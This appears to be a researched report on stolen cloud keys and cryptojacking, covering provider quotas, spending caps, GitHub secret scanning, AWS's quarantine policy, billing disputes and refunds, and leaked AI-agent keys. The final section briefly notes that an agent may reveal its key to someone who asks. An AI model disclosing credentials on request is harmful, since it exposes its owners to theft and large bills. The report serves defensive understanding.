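Spending caps would protect customers more directly, and providers have begun to offer them, but few cover virtual machines. Google Cloud's caps apply to the Gemini API, to its platform for AI agents, and to two services that run customers' code on demand. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* states that the caps don't pause continuing charges for computing and storage, so a fleet of virtual machines mining cryptocurrency would keep running. Google enforces the caps using estimated costs, which is faster than waiting for its billing reports, but enforcement still isn't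 instant, and the customer pays for any overrun.

AWS has a similar gap. At its conference in December 2026, it announced dollar limits on the use of AI models through Bedrock Gateway, part of its service for running such models. Kelly (2026) reports in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* that administrators can set a limit for each user or group, such as a higher one for researchers than for accountants. These limits cover spending on AI models, which machine quotas leave out, but they don't cap spending on machines.

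AWS is also giving a limited number of customers a monthly spend limit that does cover machines. When a project reaches the limit, AWS pauses it and stops all its resources. AWS describes the limit as the most a customer will pay for the project in a month, before tax. Its instructions for restarting a paused project mention "usage that was not charged", which suggests AWS may absorb at least some of the cost beyond the limit. If so, the customer would be protected even when the cost data arrives late.

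Some of the limit's optional controls would do little against a thief. For example, AWS can block new launches about seven days before the project would reach its limit, but this depends on a forecast, and a mining fleet can use up a month's budget in an hour. The limit also lets a thief shut down the owner's website by mining in the project until it exceeds the limit. If the owner then does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. AWS intends the limit mainly for experiments and learning, and for live services only where a short interruption is acceptable.

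A thief with enough access could presumably raise the limit, since project owners can change it. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to terms of service, dates the sign-up option that includes these limits to 17 August 2026. There has been little time to see how they work when a key is stolen.

### Did cryptojacking lead providers to lower the defaults?

There is little evidence that cryptojacking led providers to cut their default quotas, and it isn't clear that defaults have fallen everywhere.

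AWS's published default quotas for new accounts have fallen. *AWS EC2 On-Demand Instance Limits*, a guide to the 2019 change by the consultancy Cloudsoft, lists 1,152 Standard cores and 128 cores for each graphics family, while the current user guide lists 5 and zero. But given the FAQ's warning about new accounts, many of them may never have received the full 1,152. Azure's default has risen from 20 cores for a whole subscription, its unit for quotas and billing, in an old Microsoft post to 20 cores in each region for pay-as-you-go customers now.

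AWS says that quotas on new accounts help customers increase their use gradually and make large bills from a sudden, unexpected spike less likely. A spike could come from a thief or from the customer's own mistake, and AWS doesn't single out either. AWS says it began counting cores instead of machines to make limits simpler to manage. The providers don't mention mining in the reasons they give.

Google's explanation for its quotas is closer to capacity planning. Google says they protect other customers from unforeseen spikes in usage, and that the all-regions quota on some new accounts protects its systems and other users. If one customer suddenly takes thousands of cores, fewer remain for everyone else, whether that customer is a thief or a legitimate business.

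Outsiders give other explanations for the limits. Shank, in *New startups can’t acquire cloud resources*, argues that providers assume the owners of new accounts can't afford a large bill because they have no payment history. Bitnami describes the old limit of 20 machines as a guard against creating too many by accident. Cloudsoft mentions mining as a danger that a precaution with the limits can help guard against, but not as AWS's reason for setting them. Scarcity could also explain why new AWS accounts get no graphics processors.

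If mining influenced the rules, it most likely did so for free trials, which miners are known to abuse. In *Can't create instances with GPUs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a reply to hydrodog quotes trial terms that exclude graphics processors and quota increases. These exclusions would make mining less profitable, but the quoted terms don't include a reason for them. Preventing fraud may well have been one of several motives. Nothing the providers have published shows that cryptojacking caused the lower defaults.

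### Why established accounts are more exposed

Low defaults mainly protect new and small accounts. A company that has used the cloud for years may already have requested large quotas, and AWS also raises quotas automatically as an account's use grows. Google's quotas may rise with use too. Neither AWS's user guide nor its FAQ describes an automatic reduction when use falls, so an account may keep a quota that its owner no longer needs.

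According to Microsoft's 2023 report, thieves who had no permission to raise quotas used whatever spare quota they found, and often exhausted it in several regions. One thief went through the regions one by one and started machines with graphics processors in several hijacked subscriptions, all within three hours. Azure applies quotas to each subscription separately, so a thief who can reach five subscriptions can use five sets of quotas.

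The fees of more than $300,000 that Microsoft reported also suggest that some victims had more than the default quota. At the example's price of $1 per core per day, an Enterprise Agreement customer with 350 cores in each of 15 regions could lose at most $5,250 a day, so reaching $300,000 would take about 57 days. Microsoft doesn't say how long the attacks lasted or make clear whether the figure is for one victim. Either the thieves mined for a long time, or they had higher quotas, more expensive machines or more subscriptions.

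Some thieves raise the quotas first, and Microsoft has seen them do so up to a month before launching any machines. This is risky for them because Microsoft reviews quota increases on Azure, and some require a request to the support team. In a case summarised by daily.dev, attackers who had taken over an Azure administrator's account still asked Microsoft's support for higher quotas, then mined through Azure Batch, a service for running large jobs.

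AWS reviews all requests for higher machine quotas and requires a separate request for each region. Google Cloud says its broad Owner and Editor roles include permission to change quotas, so a thief with a key for either role can at least request an increase. A thief's request is hard for reviewers to detect because it comes from the account of a real customer, who may have paid the bills for years. None of the three providers gives figures on how many thieves its reviews stop.

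A quota that doesn't stop a thief can still help the owner detect one. Thieves who don't check the limits beforehand run into them, and Microsoft lists a sudden series of failed launches across several machine types as a sign of an attack. Quota increases are among the first signs that Microsoft's investigators look for, especially when several come close together or in regions that the owner doesn't normally use.

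Microsoft therefore advises customers to limit unused quota. But a company with no spare quota can't add machines quickly when its own traffic jumps, and AWS tells customers to request increases before they need them. This is much less of a problem in regions the company never uses. It can keep a generous quota where its servers run and leave the other regions at the default. In the example with 1,152 cores, this would remove most of the $17,280.

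## Finding leaked keys and quarantining them

Quotas limit what a thief can spend with a working key. Providers also search for leaked keys so they can restrict or disable them before a thief does much harm. When a key appears on GitHub, GitHub reports it to the company that issued it, which decides how to respond. AWS restricts the key and leaves further action to the customer, while Google normally disables it.

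### From a commit to a warning

Secret scanning automatically searches code and other files for exposed keys. GitHub runs it on every public repository, and owners can't change the part that reports keys to their issuers.

According to GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program*, issuers send GitHub a pattern to search for each type of key and a web address for receiving reports. GitHub advises issuers to give their keys a distinctive beginning and a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest of the key. If the checksum doesn't match, the text isn't a real key. AWS identifiers have a distinctive beginning, which makes them easier for both GitHub and thieves to find.

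When public content matches a pattern, GitHub sends the issuer the key, its type and usually the address of the page. A digital signature lets the issuer confirm that the report came from GitHub. The issuer then checks whether the key is real and decides whether to revoke it, replace it or contact the customer, as GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners* explains. In 2022, GitHub notified issuers of more than 1.7 million potential secrets, according to its *Leaked a secret?*.

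GitHub reports an AWS key only if the identifier and the secret are in the same file. This rule avoids reports about identifiers without their secrets, but it misses keys whose parts are in different files. Most leaked keys probably meet the condition, since Meli and colleagues usually found the two parts close together.

GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns. The pattern for AWS key pairs also covers pairs encoded in Base64, which hid Unit 42's first decoys from the thief. Another pattern covers AWS's temporary credentials, but GitHub reports those only to the people who run the repository, not to AWS.

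In 2019, a year before the first quarantine policy, AWS responded to one leak by phoning the customer. *What Happened When One of My AWS Keys Was Leaked* (adamj.eu) describes a programming workshop whose teacher gave each participant a key with narrow permissions. One participant published a key on GitHub, and AWS called within minutes, but the teacher was in a conference talk and ignored the unfamiliar number. No harm resulted, because the teacher had already removed the workshop's resources from the account, but a thief with a more powerful key could have exploited the delay.

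AWS now restricts a leaked key without waiting for the customer to respond. In *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*, Hercz published a key on purpose in March 2023 to time the process. AWS attached its quarantine policy after 67 seconds, and someone tried the key 13 seconds later. Just under two minutes after the leak, Hercz received an email from AWS with instructions to replace and delete the key, check the account for unauthorised activity, and reply to the support case to prevent suspension.

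Hercz thinks the outsider could still use the key because changes to permissions take a few seconds to reach all of AWS. But the request in the published log was for a list of certificates, which the quarantine policy doesn't deny. AWS refused the request because the test user had permission only to list the contents of one storage folder. If the key had carried broader permissions, AWS would have returned the list with or without the quarantine.

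Quarantine isn't always this fast. It took hours in Codatus's test, which exposed keys by making private repositories public. Hercz instead pushed a new commit to a repository that was already public. GitHub may detect new commits sooner than newly public repositories, though nobody has tested this explanation.

### Blocking the key before it is public

GitHub's push protection checks code while a developer is uploading it. If it recognises a key, it refuses the upload until the developer removes the key or bypasses the block. A key removed at this point never becomes public, so nobody has to find it before a thief does.

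GitHub first offered push protection in April 2022, as a beta for paying customers. By May 2023, when GitHub made it free for public repositories, developers using it had prevented 17,000 potential leaks, according to *Push protection is generally available, and free for all public repositories* (GitHub, 2023). That August, GitHub introduced a setting that let individual users turn on push protection for all their uploads to public repositories (*Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations*, GitHub, 2023).

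On 29 February 2024, GitHub announced that it was turning on push protection for everyone. It had detected over a million leaked secrets in public repositories in the first eight weeks of that year, according to GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024). Users can still bypass a block or turn the protection off.

The default protection has two gaps. It covers only uploads to public repositories, so a developer can put a key in a private repository and expose it later by making the repository public. If a user bypasses the block, GitHub alerts nobody unless the repository has its own push protection, as GitHub's *What is push protection?* explains. GitHub now describes repository-level push protection as off by default and part of a paid product, but GitHub's *Secret scanning and push protection are enabled by default* (March 2024) announced it as a default for new public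 repositories owned by personal accounts.

The best measurement of the effect comes from Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026). The company scanned a snapshot of 224 million public repositories, taken for training AI models, and in July 2026 tested the credentials it found. Of these, 543,699 still worked, including an AWS key in a file last changed in November 2009. The company found that push protection roughly halves the rate at which the credential types it recognises reach public code. But 51.8% of the working credentials were of types that the default settings don't block, such as MongoDB connection strings.

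GitHub blocks several types of keys, including AWS key pairs. It doesn't block ordinary Google API keys because pattern matching can't distinguish those that belong in public web pages, where they load maps, from those that can run up charges on AI models.

Truffle Security also found more working credentials per million files from 2025 than from any earlier year. But owners have had less time to disable recent leaks, so this count makes recent years look worse than they were.

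In August 2025, GitHub extended these checks to what AI agents send to public repositories through its own server for agents, and it now blocks those requests by default when they contain a recognised secret (GitHub, 2025). *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (GitHub, 2026) describes a rule that lets a project refuse proposed changes until someone has resolved the alerts about secrets in them. Anyone can already read a proposed change in a public repository, so the key's owner still has to disable the key.

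GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) describes an AI model that can detect passwords with no fixed format from the surrounding code. Some customers have been testing it in push protection since October. It will be available only to organisations that pay for GitHub's security products, so most public repositories will still rely on pattern matching.

### What the quarantine policy denies

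The prohibitions in AWS's quarantine policy override a user's permissions, so even a quarantined administrator can't start a machine. Because AWS attaches the policy to the user, it also restricts any second key the user has. Nobody can attach such a policy to the root user, so it doesn't protect against a leaked root key.

AWS created the first version on 11 August 2020. It has since added two more versions and expanded the lists:

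| Version | Created | Entries in the list of denied actions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11 August 2020 | 28 |
| Second | 21 April 2021 | 60 in March 2023, 89 since October 2024 |
| Third | 21 August 2024 | 99 since March 2026 |

The number of entries is only a rough measure, since one entry can cover many actions. For example, a single entry denies every action whose name starts with "Create" in Lightsail, AWS's simplified hosting service.

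The first version of the quarantine stopped a user from starting virtual machines. It also stopped the user from creating new users and access keys, which a thief could use to stay in the account after losing the first key. By March 2023, the second version also blocked deleting stored files and buying Reserved Instances, which are long-term commitments that machine quotas barely limit.

AWS added another 29 entries to the second version on 2 October 2024. *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* (Clark, 2024) connects them to attacks that security companies had reported. Five concern Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models. Earlier that year, Clark's employer, Sysdig, had described thieves using stolen keys to run models there. Others cover containers, which thieves had used for mining, and Amazon's email service, which they had used for spam and phishing.

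Some of these additions came late. In September 2023, Sysdig detected a mining operation called AMBERSQUID, whose operators used stolen credentials to mine through less familiar services, including one for building software and one for machine learning. AWS added entries for these services about a year later. Until then, an attacker holding a quarantined key with the right permissions could still have started miners there.

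The third version, AWS's current one, also denies actions such as deleting the keys that encrypt a customer's data. The policy has no effect on a leaked key that AWS doesn't know about. The thieves of November 2025 started virtual machines and created container clusters, both of which the policy denied by then, so the users whose keys they held can't have been under quarantine.

The policy also does not stop anything already running. If a thief starts machines before the quarantine takes effect, the owner has to find and stop them.

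### Why AWS restricts the key

AWS quarantines a leaked key instead of disabling it because the customer's own software may be using it. Suppose an employee publishes the key that an online shop's server uses to record orders. If AWS disabled the key, the shop would immediately stop taking orders. Quarantine prevents a thief from using the key to start machines, and the shop may be able to keep running until someone replaces the key.

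Replacing a key can take time. Data Center Knowledge's *Leaked Access Keys* explains that engineers must coordinate setting up the new key in the cloud with switching over every program that uses the old one. Other teams may have to change their code, so engineers are reluctant to start.

AWS says the policy aims to limit unauthorised charges "while not impacting the existing resources". That aim has become harder to meet as the list of denied actions has grown, and AWS has accepted more disruption in order to stop more kinds of theft. Since October 2024, the policy has blocked quarantined keys from reading stored files, so a website that uses such a key to load its pictures would stop showing them. The policy also blocks the key from running AI models through Bedrock, so a customer-service program that relies on the key to run a model would stop answering.

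### Google's default

Google's closest equivalent to an AWS long-lived key is a service account key, which lets a program act in a Google Cloud account. In *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys*, Liu and Martucci (2024) announced that from 16 June 2024 Google would disable such keys by default when it found them in public. They acknowledged that this could break customers' software in production, and Google let customers opt out.

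Google Cloud's *Restrict IAM service account usage* describes the two settings for handling exposed keys. The first, which Google strongly recommends, disables an exposed key as soon as Google detects the exposure. The second, called "wait for abuse", leaves the key working, but Google may disable it if someone uses it in a way that harms the platform. Under either setting, Google notifies the project's owners and security contacts and logs the exposure.

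Disabling the key doesn't cancel temporary credentials that someone has already obtained with it. These last up to an hour by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer has allowed it. To block them sooner, Google Cloud advises customers to disable the whole service account or deny it access to sensitive functions. Disabling the account also cuts off every program that uses it, so the customer may face an outage anyway.

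In July 2026, two years after Google began disabling leaked keys by default, Truffle Security's scan of GitHub found 69,041 working credentials for Google service accounts. Google had promised to disable newly detected keys, so it may not have disabled those it had detected earlier. Some customers may also have opted out, and Google may have failed to detect some keys. The scan doesn't show how many keys stayed active for each reason.

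### The August 2026 study of AWS keys

Truffle Security's study of leaked AWS keys began with 431,875 public sightings. Removing duplicates left 64,024 key pairs from 50,654 accounts. The keys had appeared between August 2022 and August 2026 in places such as code histories, container images and software packages, and all of them worked when the company's scanners first found them. On 10 August 2026, the company retested the 10,616 pairs for which it had complete credentials, about one in six, and found that 88% still worked.

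Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets, was the largest source, with 8,482 keys. Most of the datasets containing them were copies of public code, meant for training AI. A programmer who deletes a key from GitHub has no control over these copies. 43% of the keys appeared in more than one place.

Of the keys that still worked, Truffle Security linked 817 to businesses. These included 526 root keys and 242 keys belonging to users with AWS's standard administrator permissions, which together make up the 768 in the study's title. The study doesn't report how many of the 242 administrators were quarantined. Any who were would have had less than full control of their accounts, but the quarantine policy can't have restricted the 526 root keys.

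At least 929 (12%) of the 7,590 working keys that belonged to ordinary users were under quarantine. Of these, 112 carried the original quarantine policy, which AWS stopped applying in 2023, according to the study. Those 112 keys therefore still worked about three years or more after AWS learned they had leaked.

The 12% may be far too low, because Truffle Security could read the list of attached policies for only 1,157 of the 7,590 users. If it found the 929 quarantined users in those lists, which seems likely, about 80% of the users it could check were under quarantine. But 80% may be too high for all 7,590, because Truffle Security says the users it could check were more likely than others to be administrators or under quarantine. The true share could be anywhere between 12% and 80%.

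The researchers could also read the budget settings of 2,754 accounts. Only 262 of them (9.5%) had a budget alert, with a median limit of $8. Truffle Security recommends setting an alert, even at $10, to catch mining early, although billing lag can delay the alert.

### Why the study can't show how many leaks are contained

The 88% covers only keys that worked when Truffle Security's scanners found them, so it isn't the share of all leaked keys that nobody deals with. If an owner disabled a key within an hour of leaking it, the key had probably stopped working before a scanner reached it. The figure also excludes keys that push protection kept out of public repositories.

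Suppose 1,000 keys leak, and the owners disable 900 of them within an hour and forget the other 100. A scan the next day finds only those 100. If they all still work a year later, a study like this one would report that 100% of its keys had survived, even though the owners had disabled 90% of the leaked keys.

A key that still works may be under quarantine. For its basic test, Truffle Security asked AWS which user a key belonged to, and AWS still answers that question for a quarantined user. The 88% therefore includes the 929 keys that AWS had already restricted.

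*Keys on Doormats* (2026) traced credentials on public web pages through nine snapshots of the web and found that they stayed up for an average of 12 months. AWS and Azure credentials disappeared sooner than most. The paper notes that developers may have revoked or replaced them, but the snapshots can't confirm this. The data also excludes any credential that appeared and vanished between two snapshots.

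Deliberate leaks avoid this problem because the researchers know about every key from the start. AWS applied its quarantine in the tests by Unit 42, Hercz and Codatus, but these tests used few accounts and published their keys only on GitHub. A reliable figure would require tracking every key that GitHub reports to AWS over some period. Only GitHub and AWS could do that, and AWS gave no such figure when it responded to Truffle Security's study.

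### Restricting or disabling

Critics of the quarantine say that it leaves dangerous keys active. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports cloud economist Corey Quinn's argument that the policy permits far too much. A quarantined key with broad permissions can still interfere with systems and data already in the account. The Next Web notes that this is one practitioner's reading of the published policy, not a demonstrated attack. Truffle Security's simpler complaint is that AWS detected that the quarantined keys were exposed and nobody acted on it.

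In response, AWS told Infosecurity Magazine (*Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*) that it notifies customers whenever it learns of an exposed key and takes steps such as quarantine to reduce the risk "without disrupting their IT environment". It also referred to its shared responsibility model, which divides security work between AWS and its customers. According to Techzine's *More than 9,300 leaked AWS keys still active*, AWS's position is that customers have to manage and replace their own credentials under that model.

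The quarantine gives customers most of the protection they need against cryptojacking. It blocks the usual ways of renting machines, and Unit 42 concluded that it would have stopped the thief in EleKtra-Leak. The critics have a stronger case about the customer's existing data and systems, because a thief can damage those without renting new machines.

AWS's concern about disruption is convincing in the first hours after a leak, when it can't be sure what depends on the key, but much less so after three years. The typical account in Truffle Security's study spent almost nothing, so many of the keys probably support nothing important. AWS also records when each key was last used, which should help it tell abandoned keys from those that businesses depend on.

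AWS could quarantine a key immediately, then disable it if the customer hasn't replied after 90 days and nothing but the occasional scanner has used it. This might still break a program that runs once a year, but its owner would have had three months' warning.

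## Who pays the bill after a key is stolen

Quotas and quarantines can limit the charges a thief runs up, but the providers' contracts make the customer pay most of what remains. AWS has cancelled the charges in several published cases, although its agreement doesn't require it to.

### What the contracts require

AWS's Customer Agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, is the most explicit. It makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you". That includes a thief's mining and anything the customer's own AI agent does. The only exception is for activity that results from AWS's breach of the agreement. A customer who published a key would have trouble using this exception, because AWS promises only reasonable measures to help customers secure their data.

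In most disputes, the agreement also caps what either side can owe the other at the amount the customer paid for the service involved over the previous 12 months. This cap doesn't apply to the customer's duty to pay for usage. Someone who spends $17 a month could usually claim no more than about $204 from AWS, but there is no limit on what they could owe AWS for a thief's usage. AWS may charge interest of 1.5% a month on late payments.

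Under Google Cloud's published terms, customers are responsible for the security of their passwords and keys and for "any use" of the account. A January 2026 copy of the terms has the same wording, and the company's change log lists no later changes to that clause. Customers must also try to stop unauthorised use and report it promptly.

Under Google Cloud's terms before October 2025, customers couldn't cancel their obligation to pay unless the law required it. They could dispute a bill before it was due, but Google offered credit only for inaccuracies that were its own fault. A thief's charges are not inaccurate in this sense, because the machines did run. In October 2025, Google Cloud clarified that it may revise or revoke credit it has already given.

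Microsoft is vaguer with customers who buy from it directly. Its March 2019 Online Subscription Agreement requires customers to keep their credentials confidential and report possible misuse promptly, but the clause on accounts doesn't mention who pays for a thief's usage. The newer Microsoft Customer Agreement makes customers responsible for any use of the products that breaks the agreement. Mining cryptocurrency breaks Microsoft's rules, so this clause could cover a thief's mining, although it doesn't mention stolen credentials.

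Many companies buy Azure through a reseller, and Microsoft holds resellers financially liable for fraudulent activity in their accounts. If a customer loses control of an account, the reseller must either recover the money from that customer or absorb the loss.

### Five early thefts on AWS

Between about 2013 and 2015, several developers publicly described how thieves had used their AWS keys to mine cryptocurrency. All five in the table had exposed a key on GitHub.

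| Victim | How the key leaked | When the owner found out | Bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luke Chadwick | in a public repository | when AWS emailed him | $3,493 | refunded |
| Rich Mogull | in a disabled line of a test file | after 72 hours of mining | $500 | cancelled without a request |
| Ryan Hellyer | in a backup copy of a settings file | about 12 hours after the leak | $5,994 | cancelled, according to a reader's comment |
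| Andrew Hoffman | in published code, for under five minutes | the next morning | $2,375 | refunded |
| Carlo van Wyk | in a repository he meant to keep private | about ten minutes after the leak | $6,485 | refunded |

Chadwick, a programmer in Melbourne, learned of the theft in December 2013. The thief had been mining Litecoin, a cryptocurrency similar to Bitcoin. CoinDesk's *Online Thief Steals Amazon Account to Mine Litecoins in the Cloud* (2013) puts the bill slightly lower, at $3,420. iTnews' *AWS urges developers to scrub GitHub of secret keys* reports the higher figure and the refund.

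Mogull's case followed a few weeks later. He was an expert, an analyst at the security research firm Securosis, which published his account. He had kept his keys in a separate file that he didn't upload, but had forgotten about an old test file that also contained them. The thief started five large machines in California and five in Ireland, away from the regions where Mogull usually worked. Mogull had not set up billing alerts and learned of the theft from an AWS email. After he published the story, Amazon contacted him and reversed the charges, though he hadn't asked it to.

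Ryan Hellyer, a WordPress developer, put his website's code on GitHub one evening. According to his account in WP Tavern's *Ryan Hellyer's AWS Nightmare*, AWS sent an urgent warning within four hours, but he didn't read it until morning. His bill still showed $17, about what he normally spent in a month. He found more than 80 machines running in one region, shut them down and thought the problem was over. Ten minutes later he found another 80, and eventually about 600.

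Deleting the instances took two hours because the thief had turned on termination protection, a tactic thieves used again in November 2025. The bill, which had lagged behind the actual charges, then rose from $17 to $3,088 and soon afterwards to $5,994.

Hoffman removed his key from GitHub within five minutes, but woke up to four emails, a missed call from AWS and 140 running machines. He told The Register (*Dev put AWS keys on Github. Then BAD THINGS happened*) that he had exposed only keys for S3, the AWS storage service, and concluded that S3's interface could start virtual machines. More likely, his key had broader permissions than he realised.

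Van Wyk reacted fastest and got the largest bill of the five. A bug in Microsoft's programming software had made his repository public, and AWS warned him about ten minutes after he published the code. He told The Register (2015) that he immediately changed his password and revoked all his keys. But within hours, more than 20 machines were running in every region. The thief may have launched them before Van Wyk revoked the keys, or created another way into the account. AWSInsider's *Developer Hit with $6,500 AWS Bill from Visual Studio Bug* (2015) reported that AWS was refunding the money.

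### A refusal on Azure

In November 2022, someone took over a Microsoft 365 account belonging to a reseller's customer and used it to create Azure resources that cost more than $50,000 in three days. In this case, Microsoft refused a refund and cited its policy on fraud and non-payment, according to *Azure compromised account* (Chris, 2023), a post on Microsoft's support forum.

Chris objected that the policy was meant for dishonest customers, while this customer had known nothing about the machines. Microsoft's support staff also recommended fraud notifications, but these were already on and had not gone off. According to Chris, the staff later admitted that the system doesn't detect every kind of fraud. The post gives only one side of the dispute, but the refusal fits Microsoft's written rule that resellers bear such losses.

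The thief in this case had taken over a login rather than an access key, but the billing problem is the same because the customer was charged for resources they had neither ordered nor used.

### How customers ask for relief

AWS expects a victim to secure the account quickly. Mogull published the full text of the notice he received, in which AWS told him to delete or replace the exposed key, check every region for unauthorised machines, and remove any he found. AWS would suspend the account if he hadn't dealt with the key by 11 January 2014. The notice also described the exposure as a violation of the customer agreement, and it did not mention a refund.

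Most of what is known about the next steps comes from customers. AWS support gave Hellyer a list of tasks that included deleting machines the console had not shown him before. The staff then filed what they called a concession request, which needed approval from several levels of management and could take 7 to 10 working days.

The AWS agreement's clauses on accounts and fees neither require AWS to forgive charges nor limit how often a customer may ask, so AWS could refuse a first request or grant a third. The one relief the agreement provides is that AWS may choose not to bill for usage after it suspends an account, unless the customer gets the account back.

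Microsoft has published more definite conditions, but only for resellers. It may give a credit for fraud that began on or after 1 April 2023, which was too late for the theft Chris described. The main conditions are:

- The reseller must open a support ticket within 60 calendar days of the first fraudulent usage, even if nobody discovered it until later.
- The credit covers at most the first 30 days of charges.
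- The reseller can ask only once for each customer organisation.
- When the fraud began, all the reseller's administrators must have had multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

If a thief started mining on 1 March, the reseller would have until 30 April to open a ticket, and the credit could cover charges up to 30 March. Microsoft calls the credit discretionary, so it can refuse even a request that meets every condition.

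The last condition applies to the reseller's administrators, though the theft may happen in the customer's account. A careful reseller can therefore qualify after a customer's mistake, but one that left an emergency login unprotected can fail to qualify even if the customer was careful.

### Google's Cryptomining Protection Program

Google comes closest to offering a guarantee. Since June 2023, it has promised some customers up to $1 million in any 12-month period for mining it fails to detect, under terms set out in Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program*.

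To qualify for a credit, a customer must have the Premium or Enterprise tier of Security Command Center, Google's product for finding threats in a cloud account. Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* requires the customer to activate that tier for the whole organisation and follow the page's other practices. Google provides a script that customers can run to check their settings. Anyone who claims a credit must provide evidence of both the attack and the precautions.

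The program covers only Linux virtual machines, and not those that encrypt their memory. It also excludes several services that run containers or individual programs. Thieves who mine in containers on Google Cloud, as thieves did on AWS in November 2025, could therefore run up charges that the program wouldn't cover.

Google credits only the charges incurred before it warns the customer. Suppose a mining fleet starts at noon and costs $720 an hour, as in the earlier quota example. Google sends a warning at 2 p.m., and the customer shuts the fleet down at 8 the next morning. The bill is $14,400, and Google would credit at most $1,440 of it.

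Google can also fulfil its duty to notify the customer with an alert that an account has leaked credentials, even if the alert doesn't mention mining. If Google spots a key on GitHub and sends this alert before the thief starts any machines, the customer will probably get no credit, so the program helps least with the leaks that Google is best placed to notice.

Google customers must claim within 30 days of the start of the attack, even if they discover it later. Jonny Platt, the founder of a marketing software company, discovered Monero mining on his AWS account only after several weeks and a $45,000 bill, according to Digital Trends' *An Amazon crypto scam left its victim with a $45,000 bill*. A Google customer who noticed that late would have little or no time left to claim.

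For most victims this deadline matters more than the $1 million maximum, because even a fleet costing $720 an hour would total about $518,000 in 30 days. Google pays in credits that have no cash value and expire after 12 months. It decides whether a credit is due, and it can change or end the program with 30 days' notice.

### Does forgiveness make customers careless?

The main argument against forgiving these bills is that customers who expect a refund have less reason to protect their keys. Economists call this moral hazard. Limiting a key's permissions takes time, and a customer may skip the work if the provider will pay the bill after a theft.

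Even an expert like Mogull put off such work. He had planned to restrict his key and set up billing alerts but had done neither, and he called managing AWS permissions "a real pain". He assumed he would have to pay the $500, and he wrote up his plans for better protection before Amazon cancelled the charge. The prospect of paying hadn't made him careful beforehand, perhaps because he thought a theft unlikely. If so, a stricter refund policy wouldn't have changed much.

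Refunds also don't undo all the harm of a theft. Hellyer spent two hours deleting machines and then had to wait to learn whether he owed almost $6,000. Few people would leave a key exposed and risk going through that because they expected a refund.

The case for forgiving the bill is strongest for small customers. Hellyer normally spent $17 a month, so his bill equaled about 29 years of his usual spending. A much smaller charge would probably have taught him the same lesson. The provider can also absorb the loss more easily, because it bills at list price but spends much less to run machines that would otherwise have stood idle.

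Providers can forgive bills and still give customers a reason to be careful. Microsoft requires multifactor authentication and accepts only one request per customer, and Google requires customers to follow its security practices. But these conditions also exclude people who need help. A hobbyist who spends $17 a month is unlikely to buy Google's premium security product, so the firmest promise goes to customers who can already afford better protection.

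### What forgiveness does to the provider

A provider earns money from a theft if it collects the full bill. If it cancels the bill, it loses the cost of running the machines, which gives it a financial reason to catch thieves early. Google made a similar argument for its own program, saying in an announcement quoted by SecurityWeek that its approach "puts our skin in the game". Weiss (2023) quotes the company as confident that it could detect mining, which suggests that it expected to pay few claims.

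The program could also improve that detection, because customers who receive a credit must help Google's engineers collect evidence, such as the mining software and logs of the thief's actions. Evidence from attacks that Google missed can help it recognise later ones.

Google's liability ends when it sends a warning, even if the mining continues. This gives Google more reason to warn customers quickly than to stop the machines itself. It may also encourage warnings based on weak evidence, since an alert about a login through an anonymous network can be enough to end the liability. Too many false alarms would annoy customers, which should limit such warnings.

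Refunds can also draw attention to a bad billing rule. *How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode* (Willison, 2024) describes a customer whose storage received 100 million requests from strangers in one day. AWS rejected the requests but still charged for them, at a price that works out to $500 a day. It cancelled the bill as an exception. Willison called for AWS to reconsider the policy, and Jeff Barr replied for Amazon that the company agreed. No key had leaked, but as with a stolen key, the customer was billed for other people's actions.

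None of this shows how much refunding bills affects anyone's behaviour. AWS was already searching GitHub for leaked keys by January 2014, around the time it cancelled Chadwick's and Mogull's bills. That would fit with refunds having encouraged it to build defences, but AWS also had its reputation to protect. Few accounts in Truffle Security's study had budget alerts, but their owners may never have heard of refunds, so the study doesn't show whether refunds make customers less careful.

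Microsoft could run a better test with its own records by comparing how many resellers met the multifactor condition before and after it added the condition in September 2024. A rise would suggest that conditions on relief make people more careful, if Microsoft could rule out other causes.

Published cases are also a poor guide to how often customers get their money back, because they over-represent people who complained in public. They could make refunds look rarer than they are, since a refused customer may be angry enough to post, or more common, since a company may be more generous to someone with an audience. Mogull was a well-known analyst, and one reader thought his openness about the mistake had helped him.

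The comments under his article are less encouraging than the five cases in the table. Seven readers described having their own keys stolen, and the largest bill was $50,000. One had received a refund, and another said AWS had promised to reverse the charges. The other five didn't report an outcome, and several were still hoping AWS would cancel the bill.

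## How keys held by AI agents leak and what thieves do with them

The victims of the early AWS thefts had all exposed a key on GitHub. Keys held by AI agents leak there too, but an agent needs its key while it works. Copies therefore also end up in settings files, messages and logs, and on the servers that pass requests to AI models. An agent may also reveal its key to someone who asks. Many of these keys give access to paid AI models, which a thief can use without starting any machines.

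### Keys in code written with AI

GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) during 2025, 34% more than the year before (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). About 1.28 million of them were for AI services, up 81%. GitHub's push protection takes time to cover keys from new services, and GitGuardian gives the example of 113,000 leaked keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

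The company also found exposed secrets in 3.2% of commits that listed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

Claude Code commits leaked the most in August, with 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for commits written by people alone. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, the same as the human rate. GitGuardian notes that Anthropic released a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September, but the rate had been falling since August.

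The yearly and monthly figures don't quite match. The yearly average of 3.2% is 32 leaking commits per 1,000, but August, the worst month, had only 31 secrets per 1,000, and an average can't be higher than the worst month. GitGuardian probably counted the two differently. The monthly figures are more useful for judging agents today, though even the latest is a year old.

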